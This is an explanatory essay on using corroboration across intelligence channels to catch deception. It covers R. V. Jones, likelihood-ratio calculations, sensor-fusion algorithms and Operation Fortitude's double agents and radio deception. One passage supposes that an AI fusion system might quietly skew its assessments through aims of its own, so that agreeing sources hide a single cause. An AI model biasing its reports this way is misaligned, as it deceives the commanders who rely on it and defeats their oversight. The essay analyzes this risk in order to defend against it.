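# Multi-source corroboration as a defense against deception of an intelligence fusion system

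## Collection channels, fusion and the question of separation

Multi-source corroboration is the practice of checking a report about an opponent against other reports whose possible errors have different causes. Intelligence services use it to catch ordinary mistakes and deception, where the opponent has arranged for a report to be false. For example, a spy whom the opponent has turned can send a convincing account of an army that does not exist. If an aerial photograph of the same place shows empty fields, analysts have a reason to doubt the spy. Corroboration is difficult because two reports can look separate but depend on the same informant, translator or computer program.

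A collection channel is a way of gaining information about an opponent. *What is Intelligence?*, an introduction from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists six. Human intelligence comes from people. Most of it is collected openly rather than through espionage, for instance by a military attaché who counts the tanks in a parade. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted transmissions, such as a radio order to a ship or a radar pulse whose frequency reveals the type of radar. Imagery intelligence includes satellite photographs of a missile site. Measurement and signature intelligence comes from physical traces, such as the ground tremor after an underground explosion. Open-source intelligence comes from public material, such as newspapers. Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with other location data to map activity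 on the earth, so an analyst who finds that it agrees with imagery intelligence may be looking at the same photograph twice.

A coarser division separates human sources (agents, defectors, prisoners) from technical sources (intercepts, radar, imagery). It matters for deception because fooling a person usually takes different work from fooling an instrument.

Fusion means combining reports from several channels into one assessment or one displayed picture. An analyst does it by comparing a prisoner's story with an intercepted order, and an air-defense computer does it by merging the returns of two radars into one symbol on a screen. Combining channels can reveal what no single channel shows. Before the Luftwaffe attacked Allied airfields in Belgium on January 1, 1945, the headquarters of the U.S. 12th Army Group had an intercept that named an operation, Bodenplatte, but did not describe it.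 Another part of the headquarters had the interrogation of a former Luftwaffe clerk, who had described part of the plan, the use of low-flying aircraft in large numbers. Nobody connected the two, and the Allies lost several hundred aircraft. There may be reasons to keep sources separate, but they cannot justify keeping them separate permanently.

The fusion pipeline is everything between the opponent and the commander: collection, processing, combination and display. Agreement between reports counts as corroboration only if they could not easily all be wrong for the same reason. If three agencies each pass on the same defector's story, their agreement does not corroborate it. A mistake that reaches several reports because they share a source or a processing step is called a shared error.

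### Senses and links

R. V. Jones, a British physicist, built up scientific intelligence for the Air Staff during the Second World War. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, the printed version of his October 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, he compared an intelligence service to a human head. The service learns about the world through spies, electronic and photographic reconnaissance and other sources, much as the brain relies on sight, sound, smell and touch. It tries to open as many channels as it can, while its opponent tries to block some of them and send false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many as possible.

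Jones drew two pieces of advice from this. The first was to use more channels, which later writers made into a rule called Jones's Lemma. The second was to make each channel finer, so that a false signal fails to match a genuine one, which requires no second channel. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history by a former CIA deception analyst, gives an example of the second. The Soviet Union had disguised underground wartime command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, as research facilities. Overhead imagery had carried the deception, and a U.S. Air Force group used the same channel to expose it in the early 1980s, working out what the sites were for by comparing ten years of pictures for anomalies and changes.

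Jones also described each channel as a chain of links. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, radio operators took down enciphered German messages as strings of letters, and cryptographers deciphered them. Other experts repaired errors from transmission and reception. Specialist units such as Hut 3 edited the text, compared it with any parallel information and sent it to people like Jones, who interpreted it for the operational staffs. In making a point about loyalty, Jones noted that each link looks like the customer to the links behind it and like the source to the links ahead.

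Any link in the chain can fail, and the error then passes to every later link. If someone at Bletchley had wrongly repaired a garbled place name, the Air Staff would have received the mistake as the Germans' own words. And because Hut 3 had already compared the text with other information, a reader at the end of the chain could not safely count the text and that information as independent sources.

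Jones cautioned his CIA audience about drawing lessons from so small an operation. In his war, one person could still keep up with most of the relevant technology.

### Denial and deception

An opponent can attack a collection channel through denial or deception. Denial, in the American usage that Bruce sets out, is any activity that eliminates, impairs or neutralizes human or technical collection, such as hiding equipment under a camouflage net. Deception puts false or misleading information, or tailored true information, into intelligence channels to influence the judgments of analysts or the people they serve. Displaying an inflatable tank is one example. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, treat the two as a single activity in practice, since a cover story requires hiding the truth. A deceiver also needs channels that reach the victim, and benefits from feedback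 on how the victim has interpreted the information.

A deceiver controls some of the defender's channels but not others, and the defender may not be able to tell which. The deceiver decides the content of a controlled channel, such as a double agent, but can neither block nor feed an uncontrolled one.

Bruce recounts that around 1990 Libya wanted outsiders to believe that fire had disabled its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The Libyans painted burn marks on the walls, burned tires to make smoke and sent ambulances to the scene. Published American intelligence accepted the fire as real. Then an analyst who had just taken the CIA's course on deception worked through the competing explanations and found that the plant was intact and still producing. The agreement between the smoke, burn marks and ambulances added very little evidence of a fire because Libya had staged all three.

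*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, classifies deceptions by their effect on the victim. Some increase ambiguity, which leads the victim to wait for more information or spread forces thinly to cover every possibility. Before the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943, for example, British planners threatened other plausible targets around the Mediterranean, then staged two postponements of the invented landings. Later German testimony suggests confusion about both the place and the date.

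Other deceptions mislead by making one wrong answer attractive enough to remove doubt. In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. The deception built on Stalin's existing expectation that Germany would issue an ultimatum before any attack. The U.S. Army's deception manual, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), describes the intended result as an enemy who is "especially certain and very wrong." Pure cases are rare because prudent commanders seldom rely entirely on one forecast. Daniel and Herbig put Operation Fortitude, the invented threat to Calais in 1944, about three-quarters of the way from confusion to misdirection on the eve of the landings.

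An analyst who compares channels will usually see a confusing deception as disagreement between them, which at least gives the analyst a reason to ask questions. When a misleading deception works, the channels agree, with agents, radio traffic and visible preparations all pointing the same way. A service that counts agreeing sources without asking why they agree will do worst against misleading deception, the kind that Daniel and Herbig think benefits the deceiver most.

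### Three things that "separate" can mean

The advice to keep sources apart can apply to collection, processing or judgment. A service may keep them apart at any one of these stages but not the others.

Separate collection means that reports leave the opponent by different routes, and that nobody on one route learns from another what to look for. The second condition is harder to meet. Jones warned that a source who hears too much of what the service already knows may unconsciously color later reports to fit. He counted machines as well as people among the sources that a service briefs. An agent who knows that headquarters suspects a rocket site is more likely to see rockets. Yet Jones also said that on vital occasions he had found trustworthy sources who worked better the more he told them, so telling sources less to keep them independent can also reduce what the service learns from them.

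Processing is separate when no decoder, translator, database or algorithm handles both reports before someone compares them. If one office translates an intercepted order and a captured notebook and misreads the same abbreviation in both, the translations share an error even though the documents reached the service by unrelated routes. Such an office is what the Army manual calls a "filter", meaning any node on the path to the enemy decision maker that aggregates, synthesizes or biases information. Deception planners have to assess the filters on each path they mean to use, so they study the victim's processing as well as its sensors.

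Separate judgment means that people or systems assess the evidence without seeing each other's conclusions. They may still work from identical evidence. Intelligence staffs do this deliberately in what they call competitive analysis, where several teams test rival hypotheses against the same information.

Jones recounted that in December 1943 the American chiefs of staff were not wholly convinced by British warnings about the V-1 flying bomb. They thought the Germans might have planted the evidence to draw effort away from the Normandy landings, and they promised help on condition that someone they chose could see all the work behind the assessment. H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician, came to Jones's office, and the evidence convinced him within an hour. Robertson could have caught a mistake in Jones's reasoning, but he was much less well placed to catch a forgery good enough to fool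 Jones, because he was reading the same material and knew Jones's answer before he started.

Relying on one group of experts to assess reports carries a different risk. The British left chemical intelligence to their own experts at Porton Down, who dismissed reports that the Germans had something called nerve gas. Jones thought this was probably because the materials were new and Porton had no experience of them. The collection had worked, but no one else assessed the reports. Jones concluded that a service should treat expert advice as another channel and investigate it as hard as any other when it contradicts the rest.

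### Two threats and a testable claim

Jones had in mind an enemy who feeds false information into a channel. A fusion system can also mislead when no enemy is doing this. Its output may look plausible and be mostly right but err in a consistent direction because of a fault, tampering or, if it is an AI system, aims of its own. For example, it might rate every report of troop movements in one region a little too low. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, lists wider access to battlefield awareness and the integration of humans with machines among the trends changing military deception. Adding sensors generally also adds software between the sensors and the commander.

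A deceiver who controls several channels and a faulty fusion system that handles all of them might defeat corroboration in the same way. Whether by intent or by error, each makes several sources agree, and the single cause of that agreement is hidden from the commander. Both fit the Army manual's definition of a filter, since a node can bias information whether an enemy exploits it or a programmer built it badly. If the two threats are alike, both may be remedied by a path from the opponent to the commander that the common cause does not affect. Such a path may be harder to find when the fault is in the fusion system, where all the channels meet.

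The claim that separation helps could be tested by comparing two services with the same sources. One keeps human and technical reports apart through collection, processing and initial assessment before comparing them, while the other blends them early. If the claim is correct, the first service should expose deception more often or sooner, and should do so through contradictions between a channel the deceiver controlled and one the deceiver did not. If the fusion system itself is at fault, separate collection should not help on its own, but a report that bypasses the system should.

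Evidence that deceptions held up despite separate streams of reporting would count against the claim. So would evidence that most exposures came from something else, such as long study of a single channel, as at Chekhov, or an analyst with training in deception, as at Rabta.

Probability theory can establish how strongly agreement between sources supports a report if their errors are known to be independent, but it cannot establish that independence. Wartime and recent cases show how a particular deception reached its victim, and official inquiries can often trace reports to their origin using access that historians lack. Both tend to start from events already considered remarkable. Counts of historical deceptions include more cases, but they depend on how the counter defines success. Daniel and Herbig distinguish conditioning the victim's beliefs, influencing the victim's actions and benefiting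 from those actions, and they complain that deceptions are often called successful for changing beliefs alone. The counts also omit deceptions that were never discovered. Bruce gives an institutional reason to expect such gaps: anyone who uncovers a successful deception also exposes an earlier error by colleagues, which wins them few allies. Experiments on people and on machines can vary separation while holding other factors fixed, but they are usually less realistic. The most direct evidence on faulty fusion systems is the record of deployed warning and fusion systems that misreported what their sensors had detected.

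## Theory: when agreement between sources counts as evidence

*Deception Maxims*, a 1980 CIA research paper, combined two observations about collection channels as Jones's Lemma. Deception becomes harder as the number of channels available to the victim grows, because each channel needs its own false evidence. Within limits, however, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe the deception, because several channels then support the same story. According to Bruce's CIA history, the maxims came from consultants whom the agency's Office of Research and Development hired in the late 1970s because it had no deception experts of its own.

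The reasoning behind the lemma appeared earlier, in a 1957 essay by Jones on the theory of practical joking, which *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) cites for its link between humor and physics. Jones argued that a counterfeit is much easier to detect when people examine it by several means at once. Telephone hoaxes are easy because the hoaxer has only a voice to imitate. The metal strips that wartime bombers dropped to create false radar echoes worked best against defenders who had only radar on a single frequency. The most successful naval mines exploded only if they detected a ship's magnetism, sound and water pressure together, and a decoy that produced all three would have to be very like a ship. Jones concluded that it may be better to develop two or three independent means of detection than to put the same effort into one.

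Adding channels makes deception harder when each one requires a separate forgery. But one forgery sometimes serves several channels. For example, a satellite, an airline passenger and a local informant can all report the same staged column of smoke. The extra channels then take the deceiver no more work, and they make the story more convincing.

### Three reports of a landing at Calais

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence for a claim. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

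Suppose a German staff in 1944 thinks the Allies are equally likely to land at Calais or in Normandy. It has three channels, each right 80% of the time (the figures are invented), and all three point to Calais. The chance that any one channel points to Calais is 0.8 if Calais is the target and 0.2 if Normandy is. One report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which turns even odds into 4 to 1 in favor of Calais, a probability of 80%.

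Channels err independently if, for a given landing site, a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely. In that case their ratios multiply, so three reports give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Even odds become 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%.

Now add a 10% chance that the Allies control all three channels and feed the false site to each. If the real target is Normandy, the reports can agree on Calais in two ways:

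- The Allies control the channels (0.1) and all three point to Calais for certain: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- The Allies do not control them (0.9) and all three make the same honest mistake: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0072.

The total is 0.1072. If the real target is Calais, controlled channels would point to Normandy, so the reports agree on Calais only when the channels are honest and all correct. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4608. The likelihood ratio is 0.4608 ÷ 0.1072, or about 4.3, so three agreeing reports are now only slightly stronger evidence than one report from a channel known to be honest.

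If the Allies could feed only one of the channels, the other two would have to make honest mistakes for all three to agree on a false story. The first term becomes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, the total for Normandy becomes 0.0112, and the ratio is 0.4608 ÷ 0.0112, or about 41.

| Channels the Allies have a 10% chance of controlling | Chance of three Calais reports if the target is Calais | Chance if the target is Normandy | Likelihood ratio |
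|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 |
| One | 0.4608 | 0.0112 | 41 |
| Two | 0.4608 | 0.0272 | 17 |
| All three | 0.4608 | 0.1072 | 4.3 |

The last three rows have the same 10% probability of enemy control and differ only in how many channels are compromised together. A service that knows one of its agents may be a double can still rely heavily on agreement between sources, as long as whatever turned the agent could not also have affected the radio intercepts and the photographs.

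More channels do not help if the same enemy might control them all. With five channels, the likelihood ratio for unanimous reports falls to 2.9. With ten, it drops just below 1, so ten reports of Calais would be very slight evidence for Normandy. Ten honest channels that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about 11% of the time, so perfect agreement starts to suggest deception. A deceiver who understood this would have one or two channels disagree.

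### What a dissenting report is worth

Suppose instead that two channels point to Normandy while an agent reports Calais. If the staff is certain that the other channels are right, the agent is either honest and mistaken or under Allied control. An honest agent would make this mistake with probability 0.2, and a controlled agent would send the false site with probability 1, so the report is five times as likely if the agent is controlled. If the staff began with a 10% suspicion that the agent was controlled, the odds of control rise from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a probability of about 36%.

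The staff will rarely be certain about the other channels. If it treats them as honest but only 80% accurate, the agent might be right and the other two wrong. If the staff still considers the two sites equally likely beforehand, the chance of this pattern of reports is 0.32 if the agent is controlled and 0.08 if the agent is honest. That ratio of 4 raises the suspicion that the agent is controlled to 31%.

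The value of a contradiction depends on how accurate the dissenting channel normally is. If the agent is normally right 95% of the time, one contradiction favors control by 20 to 1 and raises a 10% probability of control to 69%. If the agent is normally wrong half the time, it raises that probability only to 18%. Making each channel finer, as Jones advises, therefore helps in a second way besides making forgery harder, because contradictions involving an accurate channel are harder to explain away as mistakes.

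A suspicion of 36% justifies checking the agent, though it does not establish deception. A second contradiction on an unrelated subject would raise the suspicion to 74%. The service can accumulate suspicion this way only if it knows which channel contradicted the others. Suppose a fusion program combines the three reports and displays only "Normandy, 80%", which is correct if all three channels are honest. The commander sees a reasonable forecast but no sign that one agent has contradicted two other sources.

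The arithmetic supports keeping the reports distinguishable, but it does not require separate agencies to hold them. A provenance record, which shows the original source and processing steps behind each statement in an assessment, could preserve the contradiction even in a system that combines everything early. The record would have to include what each channel reported before the other reports influenced it.

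### The ceiling that a shared step sets

The calculation for three controlled channels also applies to a shared error that no enemy caused. Suppose every stream passes through one translation office or one tracking program, and let r be the probability that this step gives all of them the same false reading. If a claim is false, the chance that every stream supports it is at least r, however good the sensors are. If the claim is true, that chance is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/r.

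When r is 5%, the ceiling is 20, and neither adding sensors nor improving them can raise it. Suppose each sensor is right 99% of the time and the faulty step always reverses the answer. One sensor gives a ratio of about 16, two give about 19, and a third leaves it at about 19. In the Calais example r was 10%, so no number of channels could have given a ratio above 10.

This derivation assumes only two possible answers, so every false reading supports the same wrong claim. If the step could produce many different false readings, r should be the probability of the specific reading that appeared, which may be much smaller. For example, a program whose errors are scattered at random across the map will rarely report the same nonexistent division twice.

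A ceiling of 20 on the likelihood ratio is tolerable for a claim that is already likely, but it matters much more for a surprising one. If a surprise attack had a prior probability of 1%, perfect agreement through the shared step would raise it to no more than 17%. One report that avoids the step can add more evidence than a dozen extra sensors that rely on it. For example, suppose an observer who is right only 80% of the time reports the attack by telephone to someone outside the system. This multiplies the ceiling by 4, to 80, and the probability of attack can then reach 45%.

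A second complete pipeline could provide even stronger evidence. If each pipeline has a 5% chance of producing the false reading and they fail independently, the ratio can be at most 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.05) = 400. But even a 1% chance that both produce it, perhaps because they use the same map database, would limit the ratio to 100.

If a fusion system is subtly wrong, r should be its error rate on the subject in question, not its average error rate. A system might be wrong 1% of the time overall, which suggests a ceiling of 100, but wrong half the time about submarines in one strait, where the ceiling is 2. Tests that average over all subjects would make its agreement about the strait look fifty times stronger than it is.

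### Counting the same report twice

Double counting happens when one report arrives by several routes and the recipient treats each arrival as new evidence. For example, if one agent's report of a landing at Calais has a likelihood ratio of 4 and reaches a staff three times, the staff might multiply 4 by 4 by 4 and get 64, when the correct ratio is still 4. People often overlook shared sources in this way, and computer networks can repeat the error many times a minute.

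Suppose a ship's radar gives an aircraft's position with an error variance of 4 square kilometers, or a typical error of 2 kilometers. The ship sends this estimate to a second ship, which has not detected the aircraft itself and sends the estimate back as a track. The usual rule for combining independent estimates is to add their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The first ship's computer adds 1/4 + 1/4 to get 1/2, which reduces the variance to 2. If the new estimate makes the round trip twice more, the variance falls to 1 and then to 0.5. The calculated typical error is then 0.7 kilometers, even though nobody has made a new observation.

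This false confidence can also make the program reject a correction. If a third ship then detects the aircraft 3 kilometers from the track, the difference is more than four times the claimed error, and the program may reject the new contact as a mistake. The same difference would be unremarkable if the program used the true error of 2 kilometers.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced a method called covariance intersection in 1997 for networks that cannot work out how much information two estimates share. A covariance matrix describes how large an estimate's errors are in each direction and how they vary together. If the two estimates are a and b, with covariance matrices A and B, the method computes the combined matrix P and the combined estimate x as follows:

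P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

x = P[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

The program picks the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes P smallest by some measure, such as its determinant. Because the weights add up to 1, P equals A when A equals B, so an estimate that comes back unchanged produces no gain.

Combining estimates that complement each other still helps. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 from east to west and 100 from north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 2 in both directions. The ordinary rule gives about 1, which is correct if the sensors are independent but too low if they are not. Covariance intersection therefore overstates the uncertainty when the sources are independent. A network that keeps good provenance records can avoid this by removing the shared information before combining the rest.

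Julier and Uhlmann's method guarantees that the combined estimate does not understate its error, whatever the correlation between the inputs, as long as neither input understates its own. Deception and biased processing violate that condition. If a faulty map shifts both tracks 5 kilometers east, the combined track will also be 5 kilometers too far east, and its error estimate will not include the shift.

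### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Engineers have studied an easier problem, in which some sensors may be badly wrong, but no more than a known number. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) represents each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that meet this condition and returns the range between them.

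For example, three sensors put a ship's distance at 10 to 20, 18 to 32 and 30 to 40 kilometers, and at most one of them is wrong. The first two intervals overlap from 18 to 20 and the last two from 30 to 32, so the algorithm returns 18 to 32. The first and third sensors cannot both be right, but the algorithm does not show which is wrong. It can identify a faulty sensor only when that sensor's interval lies entirely outside the result.

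The number of faulty sensors the system can tolerate while still giving a useful answer depends on how they fail. If the system can recognize sensors that give absurdly wide intervals, Marzullo showed that the result stays reasonably narrow as long as fewer than half the sensors are faulty. If a faulty interval may be arbitrarily wide, fewer than a third can be faulty, so it takes four sensors to tolerate one failure. If every failure is detectable, one working sensor is enough. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer proof checker to confirm that the interval always contains the correct value, provided the limit f is right.

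Marzullo assumed that the sensors fail independently. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors and found that his algorithm performed well with up to a third of them faulty. The paper also simulated two agents, each combining sensor data, to compare methods that favored accuracy with methods that favored agreement between the agents. The method that put the most weight on agreement had the largest errors of all those tested. Two command posts with identical displays may therefore have gained agreement at the expense of accuracy.

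A deceiver can choose which readings to falsify. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) models this for a physical system, such as a chemical plant, whose state changes over time according to known linear equations. An attacker controls a fixed set of sensors and can replace their readings with any numbers. The defender does not know which sensors the attacker controls, and the other sensors have no noise.

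Their condition for recovering the true state despite q attacked sensors is that any two different states must produce different readings at more than 2q sensors over the period of observation. Otherwise an attacker could create a tie. If two states differ at only four sensors and the attacker controls two of those, two readings can fit one state and two the other, and no calculation can determine which pair is false. So the defender can never correct attacks on half the sensors or more. For almost all systems of this type, any smaller number is correctable, so ten sensors can tolerate four attacks.

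Fawzi and colleagues also described the best possible method of recovery, which looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain all the data. This search is computationally hard in general, so they developed a faster approximation. An analyst does something similar by asking which story requires the fewest sources to be lying. The analyst will get the wrong answer when the enemy controls most of the sources, because the smallest set of supposed liars is then the honest ones. Marzullo's algorithm can fail in the same way. If it is set to tolerate two failures among five sensors, and an enemy makes three of them agree on a false value, it returns that value and marks the two honest sensors as faulty.

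The limit on the number of attacks needs a justification. *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) derives the same less-than-half condition for vehicles that pool measurements, and justifies its limit partly by arguing that only a small fraction of vehicles are likely to have faulty sensors at the same time. This assumption is reasonable for parts that wear out separately but poor for a fusion program that handles every measurement, since a single fault in the program can make all of them wrong.

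### When varied evidence confirms less

In the analysis so far, agreement between independent sources has been stronger evidence than agreement between sources that fail together. Philosophers call a general version of this idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, found exceptions to this thesis.

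In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable, with probability r, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability a regardless of the truth. Two positive reports from one instrument give stronger confirmation than one positive report from each of two independent instruments whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half.

If r and a are both 0.2, the product is 0.64. Two reports from the same instrument are both positive with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 if it is false, a ratio of 7.25. For two positive reports from separate instruments, the ratio is (0.36 ÷ 0.16)², or about 5.1. A broken instrument of this kind seldom gives a positive report, so two in a row suggest that it works. With separate instruments, each report supports the reliability of only one instrument.

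This exception is little help to a service that relies on one agent, because a double agent does not choose answers at random. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) changes the model so that an unreliable source is consistently biased in one direction. With the same numbers, a second report from one source adds nothing and the ratio stays at 2.25, while two independent sources still give about 5.1. Under this assumption, fully independent sources always do better than a single source in Bovens and Hartmann's comparison.

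The thesis can still fail when the reports concern different signs of the same event. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier give a numerical example that can be applied to an agent's reports about a landing. Each sign would appear 33% of the time if the landing were real and 1% of the time otherwise. The source has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of being biased toward positive reports. One positive report raises the probability of a landing from 50% to 79%, but a positive report of a second sign from the same source lowers it to 67%. Two uncommon signs would seldom appear together even before a real landing, so the second report mainly raises the probability that the source is biased, which also reaches 67%.

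In another of their examples, two independent sources raise the probability of the hypothesis to 85% when both report the same sign and to 79% when each reports a different one. If an agent reports tanks in a particular wood, an intelligence service may therefore learn more from a photograph of that wood, which tests the agent directly, than from a photograph of a harbor, even if landing craft there would also be a sign of an invasion.

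The importance of these exceptions depends on how often their conditions occur. Claveau and Grenier found that testing one sign beat testing two in 28% of their model's possible parameter combinations when the reports shared a source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. These percentages don't measure how often intelligence services meet such cases. Claveau and Grenier also found exceptions for sources that are only partly independent, and concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

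*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* makes the model more realistic by giving reliable instruments random errors and letting biased ones sometimes report against their bias. The thesis then fails in a considerably smaller range of cases. The paper also criticizes Bovens and Hartmann's model because, in it, a long run of identical reports from one instrument never counts as a sign that the instrument is unreliable.

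A separate dispute concerns agreement between different ways of processing the same data. According to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), most philosophers see value in agreement across different experimental conditions but disagree about agreement across different models. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1991 that alternative models are not like independent instruments, because they are different ways of doing the same thing and at most one of them could be right. Others reply that agreement between models can still count as evidence.

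Whether agreement between sources counts as evidence in a fusion system depends on the error in question. If two programs analyze the same radar data, their agreement can show that neither has a programming fault that the other lacks, but it cannot show whether the enemy has deceived the radar. Learned fusion models add uncertainty because programs trained on similar data may make similar mistakes even if different teams built them.

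### The missing probabilities

None of these results supplies the probabilities a service would need. In the Calais example, the answer depended heavily on the invented 10% chance that the Allies controlled all three channels. With the same reports but a 1% chance of control, the likelihood ratio would be 28 and the staff could be 97% sure of Calais. With a 30% chance, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability 54%.

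One response is to calculate with a range. Halpern and Pucella's *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* shows how to set upper and lower bounds on a belief when several accounts of the evidence's reliability are possible. One of its examples is a robot whose sensors all came from the same factory, which could be either of two. The uncertainty affects all the sensors together, so it would be a mistake to treat each sensor's quality as a separate question. The same applies to channels that one enemy may control. The range for the Calais reports would run from 54% to 97%, which is at least wide enough to show that the staff should investigate the channels before collecting more reports from them.

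Testing can narrow the range for some sources. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of archeologists who check a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. Engineers can similarly test a radar or a fusion program on known targets, although the results apply only to similar conditions. Testing is much less reliable for agents. A deceiver who controls an agent can pass on true reports for months before sending the false one that matters, so the agent's past accuracy is little evidence that the next message is true.

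The probability of control can also change in response to the defender's methods. If an enemy learns that headquarters acts only when three channels agree, it has a reason to concentrate on those three for the decision where deception would be most valuable. An error rate measured on routine reports is then likely to be too low for the occasions when the service most needs it.

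## The fictitious army of Operation Fortitude

The hypothetical staff in the Calais example assigned a 10% probability to the Allies controlling all of its channels. The real German staff in 1944 should have assigned a much higher one, because Britain controlled every German agent in Britain, Allied operators sent scripted radio traffic for the Germans to intercept, and Allied fighters largely determined where German reconnaissance aircraft could take photographs.

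The Allies used these advantages in Operation Fortitude, their deception plan for the landings in France. Fortitude South threatened Calais and Fortitude North threatened Norway. Donovan (2002) argues in *Strategic Deception*, a U.S. Army War College paper, that the Germans found the story hard to refute because agents, intercepts and aerial photographs, which he calls independent sources, all supported it. If they were independent, Fortitude is a serious counterexample to the idea that comparing human and technical sources exposes deception.

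### An army group opposite Calais

In the false story, General George Patton was assembling the First United States Army Group, or FUSAG, in southeastern England. It would cross to Calais about 45 days after a smaller landing elsewhere. Before the invasion, the story was meant to make the Germans expect it on the wrong coast and in the wrong month. Afterwards, the planners would present Normandy as a diversion meant to draw German reserves away from Calais. This second stage was harder because the Germans had to keep believing the story while fighting a real army in France.

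Much of the story was true. FUSAG already existed as a planning headquarters, and the Germans had learned of it from genuine radio traffic. They also thought highly of Patton. Many of the army group's divisions were real, but the story gave them false locations or tasks. As real divisions left for Normandy, the planners replaced them with invented ones. According to Ricklefs's *Fortitude South*, they explained Patton's own move to France by claiming that Eisenhower had demoted him for his indiscretions.

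### The agents

*Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) traces British control of the agents to 1940, when the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent 21 spies to prepare for an invasion of Britain. Twenty were caught or gave themselves up, and the other committed suicide. The Abwehr had told new arrivals to contact an agent already in place, and all of those agents were working for MI5, the British security service. The Abwehr stopped trying to send more spies after 1942. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, or "double cross", decided what the double agents could tell their German controllers.

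The most important of the double agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He had started deceiving the Abwehr on his own, sending 39 invented reports from Lisbon with the help of a map and a guidebook to England. One described a nonexistent convoy from Liverpool to Malta. German submarines prepared to intercept it, but the Abwehr went on trusting him. After he reached London in 1942, he and MI5 built up a network of 27 imaginary sub-agents. If a report turned out to be false, Garbo could keep the Abwehr's trust by blaming a sub-agent, and MI5 could invent an illness or a prison term for that sub-agent.

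Another double agent, Brutus, was Roman Czerniawski, a Polish air force officer whom the Germans had captured and sent to England as a spy. He posed as a liaison officer at FUSAG headquarters. He and Garbo usually supplied details such as shoulder badges, vehicle markings and troop movements, and left German analysts to work out the plan. In late April 1944, Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, though they were still in camp in Wales and Wiltshire. Brutus reported the same move a few days later, and the Abwehr took this as confirmation. But the same committee had approved both messages, so the second added almost no evidence.

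On the eve of the landings, Garbo tried to give Madrid a few hours' warning, with the Supreme Commander's permission. The planners had timed the warning to arrive too late for German troops to move. The Abwehr was slow to decode the message and forwarded it only at 6:08 a.m., after the bombardment had started. Garbo could still point to an accurate warning that his German controllers had failed to use.

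Around midnight on June 8 he sent the message the British had been preparing him to send. He wrote that troop concentrations in eastern and southeastern England had convinced him that Normandy was a diversion, and that the next attack would probably come at Calais. Hitler had a copy by 10 p.m. on June 9. By 7:30 the next morning he had canceled orders sending reinforcements to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division.

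### Radio, dummies and travelers

The radio deception for FUSAG began on April 24. Ricklefs recounts that many of the operators had no training in the kind of traffic the Germans were used to hearing, so the deception units recorded real exercises on magnetic wire and wrote scripts from them. Donovan writes that the messages included supply problems, pay disputes and reports of drunken soldiers in coastal towns, all in a code that was easy to break. When a real division left for its port, it stopped transmitting, and a small team kept sending messages in its name from the old location.

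German radio intelligence was capable, and the British thought it could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours. Tavares writes that the German high command used intercepts to build its picture of the invasion forces, but it is much harder to say how much the false traffic added to what the agents had already reported. An analyst who heard a FUSAG division on the radio near Dover could have compared the intercept with Garbo's report of the division's arrival, but both came from the same deception plan.

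Sources disagree about how much physical deception Fortitude used. Donovan describes whole battalions of inflatable tanks, empty tent cities with smoking stoves, and a fake oil facility near Dover that the Germans bombed and shelled. But Colonel David Strangeways, who rewrote the plan for General Montgomery, refused to carry out most of the physical deception because few German aircraft could get over England to see it. The planners did put out dummy landing craft of wood and canvas, many so light that wind and rain flipped them over or drove them aground. One explanation for the disagreement is that the Army later encouraged stories about dummies to draw attention away from the double agents.

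The deception worked poorly where German pilots did see it. According to Ricklefs, they discovered and avoided virtually all the fake airfields. This should have been useful to German intelligence, since an enemy who builds fake airfields is probably lying about something else too. But it would not have told them where the real landing would be, because ordinary air defense also uses decoy airfields to draw bombers.

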